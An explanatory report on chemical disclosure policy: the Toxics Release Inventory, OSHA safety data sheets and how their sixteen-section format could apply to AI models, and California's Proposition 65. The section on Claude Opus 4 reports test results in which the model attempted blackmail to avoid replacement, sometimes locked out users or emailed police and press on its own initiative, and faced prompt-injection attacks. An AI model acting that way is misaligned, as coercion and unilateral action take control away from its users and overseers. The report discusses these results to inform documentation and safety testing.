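The two sets of findings may be compatible. Moulton and colleagues argue that moving house is expensive, so people ignore small surprises and respond to large ones. When they assumed that prices respond in proportion to the size of the release, they found almost the same null result as Bui and Mayer. By 2000, the internet had also made the data much easier to find. People also react to health information they can understand. Moulton and colleagues cite a study of a Nevada county where news of elevated cancer rates cut house prices by roughly 15%.

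So some residents near very large polluters probably used the information. That would mean the TRI worked as a way to inform people, but it is little evidence about whether companies changed. Neither version of *Toxic Assets* tests whether power plants emitted less because nearby houses had lost value.

### What governments did with the data

State governments, unlike residents, could add to the TRI with laws of their own, and by 2004 about 35 had done so. The laws varied enough for Bui to compare them. Some states did nothing beyond the federal programme. Others required extra reporting or offered companies technical help, education and grants. A third group set statewide targets for cutting toxic releases, ranging from 10% to 70%.

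Refineries in states that added only extra reporting and help were no cleaner than refineries in states that did nothing. Where a state adopted a target, refineries released between 10 and 14 fewer pounds a year per barrel of daily capacity. That difference is larger than the whole sample's average release of about 8.8 pounds, which is possible because refineries in those states started out far dirtier, at 53.4 pounds. Bui adjusted for this high starting point, but it is still a reason for caution, because the plants that pollute most can often cut pollution most cheaply, and a state with very dirty refineries may also press them in other ways.

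Bui thinks the TRI data most likely changed refineries by prompting states to set targets, which then prompted the clean-up. Her figures support the second step better than the first, since she doesn't show that states wouldn't have acted without the data.

In *Information Disclosure Policy*, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp compared two other state practices, giving the public the raw figures for local plants and turning the figures into reports and analysis. Where states passed on raw data, companies released fewer pounds of chemicals, but the danger to health hardly changed. Health risks fell significantly in states that processed the data.

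Total pounds released can be a poor measure of danger because the TRI covers both acetone, a fairly mild solvent in small quantities, and arsenic. A plant that stops releasing 50,000 pounds of acetone and starts releasing 500 pounds of arsenic has cut its total by 99%, but its neighbours are probably worse off. Anyone who judges plants by total pounds, as newspapers tend to in their rankings, would count this as an improvement. Bae and colleagues describe simply releasing the data as ineffective and sometimes counterproductive. The early objection that raw totals mean little for public health therefore had some merit.

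Li (2019), in *Information Disclosure and Regulatory Activities*, used the TRI's size cutoff and its 1998 expansion to compare facilities that had to disclose with facilities that didn't. Regulators enforcing the Clean Air Act took significantly fewer actions against the facilities that disclosed, and they didn't seem to react when a plant's figures rose or fell from one year to the next.

Li takes this to mean that disclosure complements regulation, because other people use the data to press for improvement and regulators can turn their attention elsewhere. But regulators may instead have relaxed because a plant was filing its forms. They didn't respond to yearly changes in the figures, so they probably weren't reading them closely. This suggests that officials won't necessarily act on published data. It doesn't contradict Bui, who studied statewide targets rather than the handling of individual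 plants.

### Reductions that happen only on paper

Every study of releases so far depends on what companies reported. Bui describes TRI data as full of errors, from mistyped addresses to plants whose reported totals are smaller than the sum of their parts. The EPA's quality checks covered only about 50 plants at a time. Errors that tend in one direction are a more serious worry than random mistakes, which would make the results less precise but wouldn't create a false decline.

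Reporting thresholds can make releases appear to fall more than they did. Suppose a plant uses 10,400 pounds of solvent, just above the 10,000-pound threshold, and releases 6,000. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds and releases 5,700. Its releases have fallen by 300 pounds, but because it no longer has to report them, the TRI shows a fall of 6,000. A company could drop below the threshold on purpose, or because of an ordinary dip in business. No one can tell from the federal data how much of the 40% drop arose this way, because plants below the threshold no longer appear in it.

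The threshold for manufacturers and processors fell gradually in the first three years, which brought in more reports and should have raised the total rather than lowered it.

Sanders describes a test by de Marchi and Hamilton (2006), who compared reported emissions with readings from nearby air pollution monitors. The changes companies reported often didn't match the changes the monitors recorded. De Marchi and Hamilton also checked the first digits of the reported numbers against Benford's law, a pattern in many naturally occurring sets of figures where about 30% begin with a 1 and each higher digit is less common than the one before. Some of the reported emissions didn't fit the pattern, which suggests that companies were using rules of thumb instead of measuring or calculating carefully. Neither test proves fraud, and monitors also pick up pollution from cars and other sources. But the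 results are a good reason not to treat small changes in TRI figures as changes in pollution.

Companies can also move pollution to where they don't have to disclose it. The clearest evidence is on carbon dioxide and comes from the federal greenhouse gas programme that Tomar studied. Since 2010, facilities that emit more than 25,000 metric tons a year have had to disclose their emissions. Power plants are an unusually good test because researchers can get emissions data for all of them, even those too small to have to disclose, and for the years before the programme began. *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel-fired power plants* (Muller 2024) describes how Muller, Lavender Yang and Pierre Jinghong Liang used these data.

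Plants that had to disclose reduced their emission rates by 7% compared with plants that didn't. But the reduction disappeared when the researchers combined all of each company's plants. Companies that owned both kinds appear to have shifted emissions from the plants that disclosed to the plants that didn't, so the published figures alone would have made disclosure look successful.

The cut that Tomar found among facilities that disclosed also may not mean that the companies owning them made an overall reduction. To determine that, a researcher would also need data on the companies' facilities outside the programme.

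No one knows whether companies did the same with toxic chemicals. A firm that used 18,000 pounds of a solvent at one plant could divide the work between two sites, use 9,000 pounds at each and report nothing. Researchers caught the power companies because a separate source of data covered the smaller plants, but no such source covers most facilities below the TRI's thresholds.

### Which explanations hold up

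Action by state governments has the most support. Bui, like Bae and colleagues, found that the effect depended on what a state did with the information, though the two studies used different methods and outcomes. Collecting more information or passing it on raw had little effect on refineries or health, while setting targets and analyzing the data had more. This evidence is moderately strong at best, because Bui studied only one industry and the states that chose to act may have differed from the rest.

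The evidence for pressure inside companies is more circumstantial. Managers near headquarters did better with the newly listed chemicals, and the facilities Tomar studied seem to have compared themselves with their peers, but neither finding shows that the TRI lowered releases overall. Investors probably noticed the first figures in 1989. Konar and Cohen is the main evidence that their reaction led to cleaner plants, and it is hard to reconcile with the slower progress of publicly traded companies. The evidence for pressure from neighbours is the weakest. House prices near the largest polluters may have fallen, but no study here connects that to a reduction in releases.

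Bui doubts there will ever be definitive evidence on whether disclosure alone works. More years of data won't necessarily help. *Grow and Pollute but Invest and Clean* (2026) uses TRI reports from 1992 to 2023 to relate a plant's releases to the finances and executives of its parent company. It includes only facilities that appear in the data throughout, so it can't compare them with plants that didn't disclose. It also lacks a comparison with the years before 1987, because nobody was counting releases then.

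## What does a chemical safety data sheet do, and could AI models have one?

Safety data sheets are mainly for workplaces. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, requires them under its Hazard Communication Standard. Facilities may also send them to planners and fire departments under EPCRA.

AI developers already publish documents that resemble data sheets, and most of the sixteen headings on a chemical sheet would make sense for a model. The headings that depend on agreed measurements would be difficult to adapt. Chemical sheets also contain many errors, even about substances that scientists have studied for decades, so AI developers could adopt the format and still produce unreliable documents.

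### From the manufacturer to the worker

OSHA published the standard on November 25, 1983, after ten years of work that included an abandoned plan to write it jointly with the EPA. Some chemical companies already gave their customers safety sheets voluntarily. According to OSHA's *Hazard Communication in the 21st Century Workplace* (2004), those early sheets varied widely in quality, and many omitted trade secrets. AI documentation today also varies widely in quality, and much of it omits trade secrets.

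Under the standard, the manufacturer or importer first classifies the chemical by comparing the evidence with OSHA's criteria for each type of hazard, such as flammability or cancer. The TRI and Proposition 65 apply only to listed chemicals, but this standard covers any chemical that meets the criteria, including a new one. The manufacturer then labels the container and writes the sheet. The employer who buys the chemical must give workers access to the label and the sheet and train them to use the information. By 2004 the standard applied to about 650,000 products and more than 30 million workers.

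The standard requires manufacturers to pass on existing evidence, but not to produce more. For example, it doesn't require anyone to test whether a solvent soaks through a particular kind of glove. A single positive study used to be enough to classify a chemical as hazardous, but the rule now calls for a judgement of all the evidence.

The label carries a standard signal word, either "Danger" or the milder "Warning", that shows how severe the hazard is. It also has hazard statements, which are fixed phrases such as "May cause cancer", and pictograms, which are symbols in a red diamond, such as a flame or a skull and crossbones. Precautionary statements give basic instructions, such as wearing gloves. For example, a drum of benzene carries the word "Danger", a flame, and statements that the liquid is highly flammable and may cause cancer.

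These elements describe the hazard, not the risk, so OSHA expects employers to use training to explain the risk in their own workplace. OSHA kept the label short because people are less likely to read a long one, and put the detail in the data sheet.

### The sixteen sections

OSHA's *Safety Data Sheets (Mandatory)* sets out what each section must contain. Sections 1 to 3 identify the product and its supplier, its hazards and its ingredients. Sections 4 to 6 cover first aid, fire-fighting and accidental releases. Section 7 explains how to handle and store the chemical, and Section 8 gives exposure limits and protective equipment.

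Section 9 lists physical and chemical properties such as boiling point, Section 10 covers stability and dangerous reactions, and Section 11 describes effects on health. Sections 12 to 15, on ecological effects, disposal, transport and regulation, are optional under OSHA's rules. Section 16 gives the date of the last revision.

Some of the most useful rules concern missing information. If the manufacturer finds nothing relevant for a subheading, the sheet must state that no information is available. If an untested mixture contains ingredients of unknown acute toxicity, the sheet must state what percentage of the mixture they make up. Readers can therefore tell a hazard nobody has studied from one the manufacturer forgot to mention.

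Before 2012, manufacturers could arrange the information on a sheet however they liked, because companies that already wrote sheets had objected to changing them. That year OSHA adopted the Globally Harmonized System, a United Nations scheme that gives countries common hazard categories, label elements and the sixteen-section format. OSHA says the new sheets contain largely the same information as before.

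A second revision, in May 2024, brought the American rules into line with newer editions of the UN system, which Molé (2026), writing for a safety software company, identifies as the seventh and parts of the eighth. The changes to the sheet itself are modest. Compared with the 2012 wording in OSHA's *Appendix D to §1910.1200*, Section 9 now includes particle characteristics, and Section 11 includes relevant interactions with other substances. A manufacturer that lacks data on a chemical and uses data on related chemicals instead must now disclose this and explain the method.

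The 2024 revision takes effect in stages. In January 2026 OSHA postponed every deadline by four months because its own guidance wasn't ready. OSHA's *Hazard Communication Standard* (2026) gives the new dates:

| | Manufacturers, importers and distributors | Employers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single substances | May 19, 2026 | November 20, 2026 |
| Mixtures | November 19, 2027 | May 19, 2028 |

Until its deadline, a company may follow the 2012 version, the 2024 version or a combination of the two.

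### How accurate are the sheets?

Researchers have found serious errors in data sheets for decades. ILPI, a publisher of chemical safety reference material, quotes a 1997 review for OSHA in which an expert panel found that only 11% of the sheets it checked were accurate on all four subjects examined: health effects, first aid, protective equipment and exposure limits. *Accuracy, comprehensibility, and use of material safety data sheets* (2008) reviewed 24 studies and also found relatively poor accuracy. Most of the studies that checked for missing chemicals found that the sheets omitted some of those present, including known carcinogens.

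OSHA objected in 2004 that such studies were small, often old, and sometimes stricter than the law. One counted a sheet as wrong for saying "respiratory sensitization" instead of "asthma", although OSHA would have accepted either.

In a larger check, the BlueGreen Alliance (a coalition of trade unions and environmental groups) and the software company Clearya used software to examine 655 sheets for 34 chemicals. They chose chemicals that at least three official bodies had linked to the same hazard, to avoid disputed cases. BlueGreen Alliance's *The Study* reports that 30% of the sheets had inaccurate hazard warnings. Of the 512 sheets for carcinogens, 15% did not mention cancer in the hazard section. Of the 372 sheets for chemicals that are hazardous to reproduction, 21% omitted that hazard. One sheet for vinyl chloride, a known human carcinogen, listed only irritation of the skin, eyes and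 lungs.

The alliance campaigns on chemical safety, and its 34 chemicals aren't a random sample, so the 30% may not apply to sheets in general. Some of the official lists it used come from Japan and Australia, and an American manufacturer could legally classify a chemical differently. But these chemicals are well studied, so accurate sheets for them should be the easiest to write.

Some of the errors occur because small companies have few experts and OSHA sets no qualifications for the people who write the sheets. But large producers make errors too. In a separate sample of 34 sheets from 3M, BASF and Covestro, 7 of the 30 sheets for chemicals toxic to reproduction stated that hazard inaccurately.

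Ten percent of European sheets omitted this hazard, compared with 22% in the United States and 27% in Asia and the Pacific. One possible reason is that the European Union sets binding classifications for many dangerous substances, while American manufacturers classify their own. For cancer, however, the gap was smaller, at 12% against 15%.

The new format doesn't seem to have made the contents much more accurate. In a study described in *NanoSafe III*, Eastlake and colleagues evaluated 67 sheets for commercial nanomaterials, which are substances made of extremely small particles, after the 2012 change. They judged 36% unreliable and another 36% only partly reliable. The remaining 28% is similar to the 17% to 33% of nanomaterial sheets that reviewers had found adequate before the change. Many suppliers had copied data for the ordinary form of the material, even though particle size can change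 how a substance behaves.

### Can workers understand them?

Even an accurate sheet can be too hard for the person handling the chemical to understand. The 1997 review quoted by ILPI found that literate workers understood about 60% of the health and safety information. *Safety Data Sheets as a Hazard Communication Tool* (Ho and Tenkate, 2024) cites another study in which 39% of 160 tradespeople found the sheets hard to understand.

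To find out whether the sixteen-section format had helped, Ho and Tenkate calculated the reading level of 45 Canadian sheets from 2019 or later, each from a different manufacturer. The averages ranged from grade 9.6 to 13.7, depending on the formula. Guidance on health materials treats grades 6 to 8 as the minimum acceptable standard. The fire-fighting instructions, which someone may need in a hurry, reached grade 15.3 on one formula.

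The researchers also scored the sheets with a checklist for health materials and rated 39 of the 45 "not suitable" for people with low literacy. The checklist was designed for patient leaflets, so some of its criteria are a poor fit for technical documents. When the researchers adapted it, the average score improved but stayed in the lowest category. They also found that the first-aid instructions in 56% of the sheets didn't properly match the hazard statements. This is a more serious problem than the reading level because it affects expert readers too.

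Standardization did improve navigation. Almost all the sheets scored top marks for headings that help readers find their place, and all of them did for typography. But *Essential Safety Sheet in University Hospital and Healthcare Laboratories* gives 8 to 16 pages as the typical length of a safety data sheet and argues that this slows people down in an emergency.

Symbols aren't an easy substitute for text. *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards* tested 68 hospital cleaners in Tehran on eleven warning signs. Nine of the signs fell short of the American standard for safety symbols because too few cleaners understood them. The study was small and covered only one city, but the cleaners had more than nine years' experience on average.

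OSHA answered in 2004 that it had never intended the sheets mainly for workers. They are reference documents for doctors, safety engineers and other professionals, while labels and training are for everyone else. OSHA rejected proposals for a second, simpler sheet because it would repeat the label and double the paperwork. It also noted that many employers compare sheets before buying and choose the least hazardous product. Workers can benefit from that choice without reading the sheets.

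### What AI developers publish

Documentation for AI models began as short descriptions of systems much simpler than today's. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed that developers publish a page or two with each model, covering its intended uses, its training data and how well it performed for different groups of people. One of their examples was a card for a program that detected smiles in photographs, which let users check whether the program worked as well for older women as for younger men.

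Frontier developers now publish system cards, which describe a model's tests, capabilities, risks and safeguards. The word "system" refers to the model plus the filters and other software used with it. The cards can exceed a hundred pages. Each developer chooses its own headings and tests, as chemical companies did before 2012.

The European Union has the closest thing to a standard form. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, includes a Model Documentation Form with fixed fields for the model's properties, permitted uses, training process, data, computing power and energy use. Each field is marked for regulators or for companies that build products on the model, so part of the form passes along the supply chain, as a data sheet does. But the form has no section that classifies hazards, and developers who sign the code report severe risks to regulators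 separately.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose, using 100 yes-or-no indicators that range from the sources of training data to a model's effects after release. The average was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI finished in the middle. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives Meta's score as 31, down from 60.

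The fall partly reflects a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the 2025 edition made several indicators stricter and added others. Companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before, and the researchers had to compile the information on six companies themselves.

Some companies, however, disclosed less than before. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy and carbon emissions involved in training its model, but in 2025 it didn't.

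The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses were the most transparent. Stanford CRFM found that they scored around five times as many points as the others for disclosure about the data, computing power and other resources used to build models. Business customers may be demanding documents that ordinary users don't ask for, much as employers now expect a data sheet with the chemicals they buy. Four companies are too few to establish this, but the pattern suggests that an AI data sheet might work best as a document for purchasers.

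Another limit of the index is that it awards points for disclosing something without checking whether the disclosure is correct. By the same scoring, the vinyl chloride sheet that left out cancer would have earned credit for having a hazard section.

### Sixteen sections for a model

Kolt and colleagues suggest that model cards could record how a developer trained and tested a model, what people should use it for and how the developer will maintain it. A chemical safety data sheet covers more, especially about emergencies. The table describes each section of the sheet.

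| Section | What an AI sheet could contain | Does it transfer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Identification | Name, exact version, developer, intended uses, emergency contact | Yes |
| 2. Hazards | Dangerous capabilities and known failures | Yes, but without agreed categories |
| 3. Ingredients | Training data, model size, other models used to build it | Partly, since developers keep much of this secret |
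| 4. First aid | What to do after following harmful advice | Partly |
| 5. Fire-fighting | How to stop an AI agent that is causing damage | Yes |
| 6. Accidental release | What to do if someone steals the model or its users' data | Partly, since nobody can recover every copy |
| 7. Handling and storage | Permissions to withhold, when to require human approval, security | Yes |
| 8. Exposure limits and protection | Filters, monitoring and other safeguards | Safeguards only, with no counterpart to exposure limits |
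| 9. Physical and chemical properties | Types of input, context length, scores on standard tests | Partly, since few test methods are agreed |
| 10. Stability and reactivity | Behaviour with tools, in long sessions and under hostile prompts | Partly |
| 11. Health effects | Results of tests for severe harm | Partly, with no common unit |
| 12. Ecological effects | Energy use and emissions | Yes |
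| 13. Disposal | Retirement date and what happens to stored data | Yes |
| 14. Transport | Secure transfer of the model's files | Only for models that customers run themselves |
| 15. Regulation | Laws and published commitments that apply | Yes |
| 16. Revision date | Date and list of changes | Yes |

The lack of an exposure limit for AI is a serious gap. OSHA limits benzene in workplace air to one part per million, averaged over an eight-hour shift, and an employer can measure the air to check compliance. For AI, nobody has established even what to measure, because the danger depends much more on what people use a model for than on how much they use it.

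The lack of agreed tests affects Sections 9 and 11. A liquid's flash point is the lowest temperature at which its vapour will ignite, and two laboratories following the same method should get nearly the same number. But two AI developers testing whether a model can help to make a weapon may use different questions, graders and definitions of success. Wan and colleagues found that developers often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test material, so a model may have scored well only because it had seen the answers before.

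OSHA's rules on missing information would be easy to adopt for AI models now. A rule could require a developer with no reliable result for a heading to write "no information available" there. A developer that relied on tests of an earlier model could say so, as a chemical company must when it uses data from a related substance.

### A partly completed sheet for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 has enough material to fill part of such a sheet. Newer models exist, but *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (Stanford CRFM, 2025) lists Claude 4 as the Anthropic model the index scored, so the card and the index's findings date from the same period.

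| Section | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Identification | Claude Opus 4, made by Anthropic. A general-purpose model that can answer at once or reason at length first. |
| 2. Hazards | Anthropic could not rule out that the model would give significant help to people trying to make biological or chemical weapons. |
| 3. Ingredients | Public web pages up to March 2025, licensed data, work by paid contractors, data from users who agreed, and data generated by Anthropic. Quantities and model size: not disclosed. |
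| 7. Handling | Take care with instructions to "take initiative" when the model has access to tools and the situation could look like wrongdoing. |
| 8. Exposure limits and protection | Limit: none exists. Protection: stricter safeguards against weapons misuse and theft of the model. |
| 10. Stability and reactivity | In a fictional test where the model faced replacement and had compromising information about an engineer, it attempted blackmail in 84% of runs of one version. |
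| 11. Severe harm | In a small trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored about 2.5 times as high with the model as people using only the internet. |
| 16. Revision date | May 2025 |

The handling advice came from another set of tests. Researchers gave the model access to a computer, told it to act boldly, and let it find evidence of serious fraud by its user. The model sometimes locked the user out of the system or emailed the police and the press. A company that wants an AI agent to manage its accounts would find this advice useful. It might well miss the advice in a document of over a hundred pages, but a fixed heading would make it hard to overlook.

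The two numbers are harder to use. The 84% comes from a scenario that Anthropic designed to leave the model few other options, so it doesn't estimate how often blackmail would happen in an office. The 2.5 comes from a small trial of written plans that nobody tried to carry out. A toxicologist can use a chemical's lethal dose to estimate roughly how dangerous an exposure is for a person of a given weight, but no comparable method exists for turning either of these figures into a probability of harm.

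The table omits the emergency sections because a system card is mainly a report on tests, with little advice for a customer whose agent has just started deleting files. OSHA's format puts emergency information near the front, where a responder will find it. This may be the most practical feature for AI developers to copy.

### Can a sheet describe something that keeps changing?

A model's behaviour is much less constant than a chemical's properties. Benzene boils at about 80°C whoever buys it, so a sheet written years ago still gives the right figure. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) explains that a model's outputs can change with the context, the wording of a request and earlier parts of a conversation, which makes failures hard to reproduce. The developer may update the model, and customers may connect it to tools the developer never tested.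 On this view, a data sheet for a model would be out of date or irrelevant almost as soon as it was published.

Section 10 of a chemical safety data sheet already deals with changing conditions, because a substance that is safe on its own may explode when heated or mixed with something else. Manufacturers must also revise a sheet within three months of learning significant new information about a hazard. Three months would be far too long for an AI model, which can change overnight, so developers would have to revise the sheet with each update. They could also keep the old versions, as the EU code already asks companies to do with their documentation for ten years. Someone would also have to decide which updates are large enough to require new tests.

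*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) offers aviation software as a precedent. Aviation standards require documentation throughout the software's life so that authorities can audit it. This shows that regulators can demand current documents for a complex, changing product. But engineers write aviation software to meet stated requirements, and an inspector can trace each requirement to a piece of code and a test. An inspector could trace how Anthropic tested AI models for blackmail, but could not trace where the behavior came from, because nobody wrote a requirement or a line of code for it.

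A sheet could also describe the whole system that people use, including its safeguards. Anthropic tested whether attackers could hijack Claude Opus 4 by hiding instructions in material it read while operating a computer. About 71% of attacks failed against the model alone, and 89% failed when additional safeguards were in place. A customer needs to know which figure applies to the product they are buying.

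Many products built on an AI model come from companies other than its developer, which add their own instructions and tools. The rules for chemical mixtures suggest how to divide the work of disclosure between them. A paint manufacturer buys solvents, each with its own sheet, and writes a new sheet for the paint. If it hasn't tested the paint, it must usually assume the paint has the same effects as its hazardous ingredients. A company that builds an AI agent could likewise assume that the model's known failures carry over unless its own tests show otherwise.

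That assumption would still miss dangers that arise only from the combination. A model that can only write text gains the ability to delete a company's files once someone gives it access to the server. Chemists can list the materials that react badly with bleach because those reactions are well known and fairly few. A developer could list the tools it has tested, but its customers will always think of others. The company that connects the tools would therefore have to test the combination and write that part of the sheet itself.

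## What does Proposition 65 require, and has it reduced exposure?

Proposition 65 requires businesses in California to warn people before exposing them to chemicals on a state list. The warnings appear on products, shop shelves and the walls of parking garages, so they reach the public directly, unlike safety data sheets. Private citizens can sue a business that fails to warn, and they keep part of any penalty.

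Interviews suggest that the law has led large manufacturers to remove listed chemicals from their products. It is much harder to tell whether people's exposure has fallen as a result. Levels of many listed chemicals in Americans' bodies have fallen, but they fell about as much outside California as inside it, and levels of most of the unlisted chemicals that researchers examined also fell.

### What voters passed in 1986

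Californians approved Proposition 65 with nearly two-thirds of the vote in November 1986, a few weeks after EPCRA became law. Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, describe it as partly a response to news of toxic chemicals in drinking water. The campaign told voters that chemicals that might cause cancer or sterility had already reached children in five cities. According to its main author, David Roe, the measure was also meant to hurt the Republican governor, George Deukmejian, in that year's election, which he won in a landslide.

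Proposition 65, officially the Safe Drinking Water and Toxic Enforcement Act, has two main rules. One bars businesses from discharging listed chemicals into drinking water above certain levels, and the other is a duty to warn. Polsky later told the State Assembly that the discharge rule was a particular concern of the drafters, but it has mattered much less in practice than the duty to warn. Supporters expected other states to copy the law and Congress eventually to adopt it. Congress never did, and an attempt in Ohio failed in 1992.

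Because voters passed the law directly, the legislature can amend it only by a two-thirds vote in both houses, and only in ways that further its purposes. The California Chamber of Commerce, a business group that wants to change the law, complains in *Proposition 65* (2025) that these limits have prevented serious reform for decades. The direct vote also helps explain why the law is so strict, since its drafters never had to bargain with opponents in the legislature.

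### The list and the warning

The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), a state agency, maintains the list. *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States* (Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 950 entries covering over 850 chemicals. Some chemicals appear twice because they cause both cancer and reproductive harm.

California can list a chemical automatically when another expert body named in the law identifies it as dangerous, or after a review by the state's own scientific committees. Most entries rely on other bodies' conclusions, but by 2020 OEHHA had added 56 carcinogens and 55 reproductive toxicants that no other authority had listed for those effects. The official phrase "known to the State" covers many chemicals shown to cause harm only in animals.

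A business with ten or more employees must start giving a "clear and reasonable" warning within a year of California listing a chemical. Businesses can write their own warnings, but most use wording that OEHHA has approved, which protects them from lawsuits over the text. For decades the standard warning said that a product contained chemicals known to cause cancer, without naming any. OEHHA has required more detail since 2018, and in December 2024 it decided that even the short version must name at least one chemical. Businesses have three years to change their labels.

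The warning must also come before the exposure. Many shops print receipts on paper coated with bisphenol S (BPS), a listed chemical that can pass through the skin. The National Law Review's *Your Proposition 65 2025 “Wrapped”* (2026) reports OEHHA's advice that a warning on the receipt does not meet its rules, because the customer is already holding the paper. The shop could instead put a sign by the cash register, email its receipts or buy different paper.

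### How much exposure requires a warning?

A business has to warn about a listed chemical only when exposure exceeds a threshold. For a carcinogen, the threshold is the daily dose that would cause one extra case of cancer among 100,000 people exposed for a lifetime. For a chemical that harms reproduction, it is one thousandth of the dose at which researchers observed no effect.

OEHHA has published safe harbor levels for more than 300 chemicals, so businesses can compare their products with an official number. For the other listed chemicals, a business has to work out its own threshold, and if someone sues, each side brings experts to argue for its own figure.

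The cancer threshold depends on the chemical's potency, which is the extra lifetime risk for each milligram a person takes in per kilogram of body weight per day. Scientists usually estimate potency from animals given much higher doses, and assume that the risk falls in proportion to the dose. The extra risk to a person is then:

extra risk = potency × (daily dose ÷ body weight)

Setting the extra risk at 1 in 100,000, or 0.00001, and rearranging gives the safe harbor level:

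safe harbor level = (0.00001 × body weight) ÷ potency

Suppose a chemical has a potency of 0.1 and the calculation assumes a 70-kilogram adult. The safe harbor level is 0.00001 × 70 ÷ 0.1 = 0.007 milligrams, or 7 micrograms, a day. A snack that gives its typical consumer 2 micrograms a day needs no warning, while one that gives them 10 micrograms needs one. If the chemical were ten times as potent, the level would be 0.7 micrograms and both snacks would need a warning.

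The test for reproductive harm is simpler. If researchers see no effect at a dose equivalent to 20 milligrams a day for a person, the threshold is one-thousandth of that, or 20 micrograms a day. A product that delivers 40 micrograms a day must carry a warning, even though that is one five-hundredth of the dose that had no observed effect.

The list identifies hazards, and these thresholds add an estimate of risk, but someone reading the label learns only about the hazard. A product slightly above the threshold can carry the same warning as one at a hundred times the threshold.

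### Who has to prove what

A plaintiff suing under Proposition 65 has to show only that a listed chemical is present, even at a very low level, according to Hunton, a law firm that advises businesses. The business must then prove that the exposure is too low to require a warning. In most lawsuits, the plaintiff would have to prove that the exposure was high enough to break the law.

In the snack example, a laboratory test showing 2 micrograms per serving could be enough for a plaintiff to sue. The company is within the law if people eat one serving a day, but it has to prove how much they eat, and the plaintiff's expert may claim they eat four. Hunton says most cases settle because this burden is hard to meet.

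Even the method of measuring exposure can be in dispute. Someone who eats a food containing 7 micrograms of cadmium once a week takes in 7 micrograms that day but averages 1 microgram a day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) describes dozens of cadmium cases that a court has combined to decide whether companies may use the average.

### Enforcement by private plaintiffs

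The Attorney General, district attorneys and some city attorneys can enforce the law. If none of them is pursuing a violation, anyone may sue after giving the business 60 days' notice. For a claim about a missing warning, the notice must include a certificate stating that someone with relevant expertise has reviewed the evidence and found a reasonable basis for the case.

Penalties can reach $2,500 per violation per day. The plaintiff keeps 25% and OEHHA receives the rest. A separate California law lets successful plaintiffs recover their legal fees. Plaintiffs in EPCRA citizen suits don't receive a share of the penalty.

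Private plaintiffs have filed thousands of lawsuits, compared with hundreds by public officials. By 2017 the law had led to more than 22,000 of the 60-day notices, according to a handbook that Polsky and Schwarzman cite. The settlement figures in the table come from CalChamber and Hunton.

| Year | Settlements | Total payments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | More than 890 | More than $26 million |
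| 2023 | | More than $50 million |
| 2024 | More than 1,300 | More than $101 million |

The average settlement rose from about $30,000 in 2022 to $78,000 in 2024, although a few very large payments could account for much of the increase. CalChamber credits its figures to the California Attorney General, but the Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlements by Year* lists official summaries only up to 2019. The public therefore gets recent totals mainly from businesses and lawyers who have reason to emphasise the cost.

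The monthly number of new notices varied widely in 2025. Keller and Heckman's *July 2025 Bounty Hunter Plaintiff Claims* counted 623 new and amended notices, while the firm's *November 2025 Bounty Hunter Plaintiff Claims* counted 316. Greenberg Traurig reported more than 2,600 notices in 2026 by the middle of the year.

Plaintiffs tend to target a few products at a time. In the third quarter of 2025, food and herbal supplements accounted for 43% of notices, and BPS in receipts and stickers for another 33%, according to the testing company Bureau Veritas' *CA Proposition 65* (2025). New science doesn't always explain why the targets change. California listed aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds that grow on crops, as carcinogens in the 1980s. Nobody sent a notice about them until August 2025, but enforcers sent about 60 in the first part of 2026.

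### What companies say they changed

Unlike the TRI, Proposition 65 doesn't produce yearly figures that researchers can use to judge its effect. A company that removes a listed chemical doesn't have to tell anyone, and even when a settlement requires a new formula, the public rarely learns whether the company adopted it.

Jennifer Ohayon, Polsky and Schwarzman therefore asked companies directly. They interviewed 32 business leaders at major manufacturers and retailers in more than a dozen sectors, including clothing, cleaning products and health care. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports three main results:

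- 78% of those interviewed said the law had prompted businesses to reformulate products;
- 81% of the manufacturers used the list to decide which chemicals to avoid in their products or raw materials;
- 63% of the manufacturers said it also led them to reformulate products sold outside California.

They said they mainly wanted to avoid putting a cancer warning on their products. Many preferred to remove the chemical entirely, even when reducing it below the safe harbor level would have been enough. The warning requirement therefore changed products before shoppers saw any warning, so this effect doesn't depend on whether shoppers heed warnings.

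Companies also use the list to question their suppliers. A furniture company may not know what is in the foam it buys, and the foam manufacturer may prefer not to say. Food Packaging Forum's *California’s Proposition 65 influences industry decision making, research shows* reports that 69% of interviewees used Proposition 65 to request information about ingredients. Several had dropped suppliers that wouldn't change their formulas.

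These answers are good evidence that some large companies take the law seriously, but they can't show how common such changes are, because 32 people at major firms don't represent the thousands of businesses the law covers. A company with fifteen employees probably has less influence over its suppliers. Managers may also overstate how much they have done, and the percentages don't measure how much of any chemical left the market.

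### Effects through other laws

Polsky and Schwarzman used legislative records and interviews to look for effects beyond warnings and lawsuits. They argue that Proposition 65 cases about lead in jewellery led to legal limits on toxic metals in jewellery, and that the science behind the state's chemical listings supported the country's first restrictions on phthalates, a family of chemicals that soften plastic. They also say the law influenced limits on workers' exposure to chemicals.

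Other California programmes have used the Proposition 65 chemical list as a starting point for their own rules, which saves officials the slow work of assembling a list and defending each entry. A company might therefore remove a chemical because of a later ban that drew on the list, without anyone connecting the change to Proposition 65.

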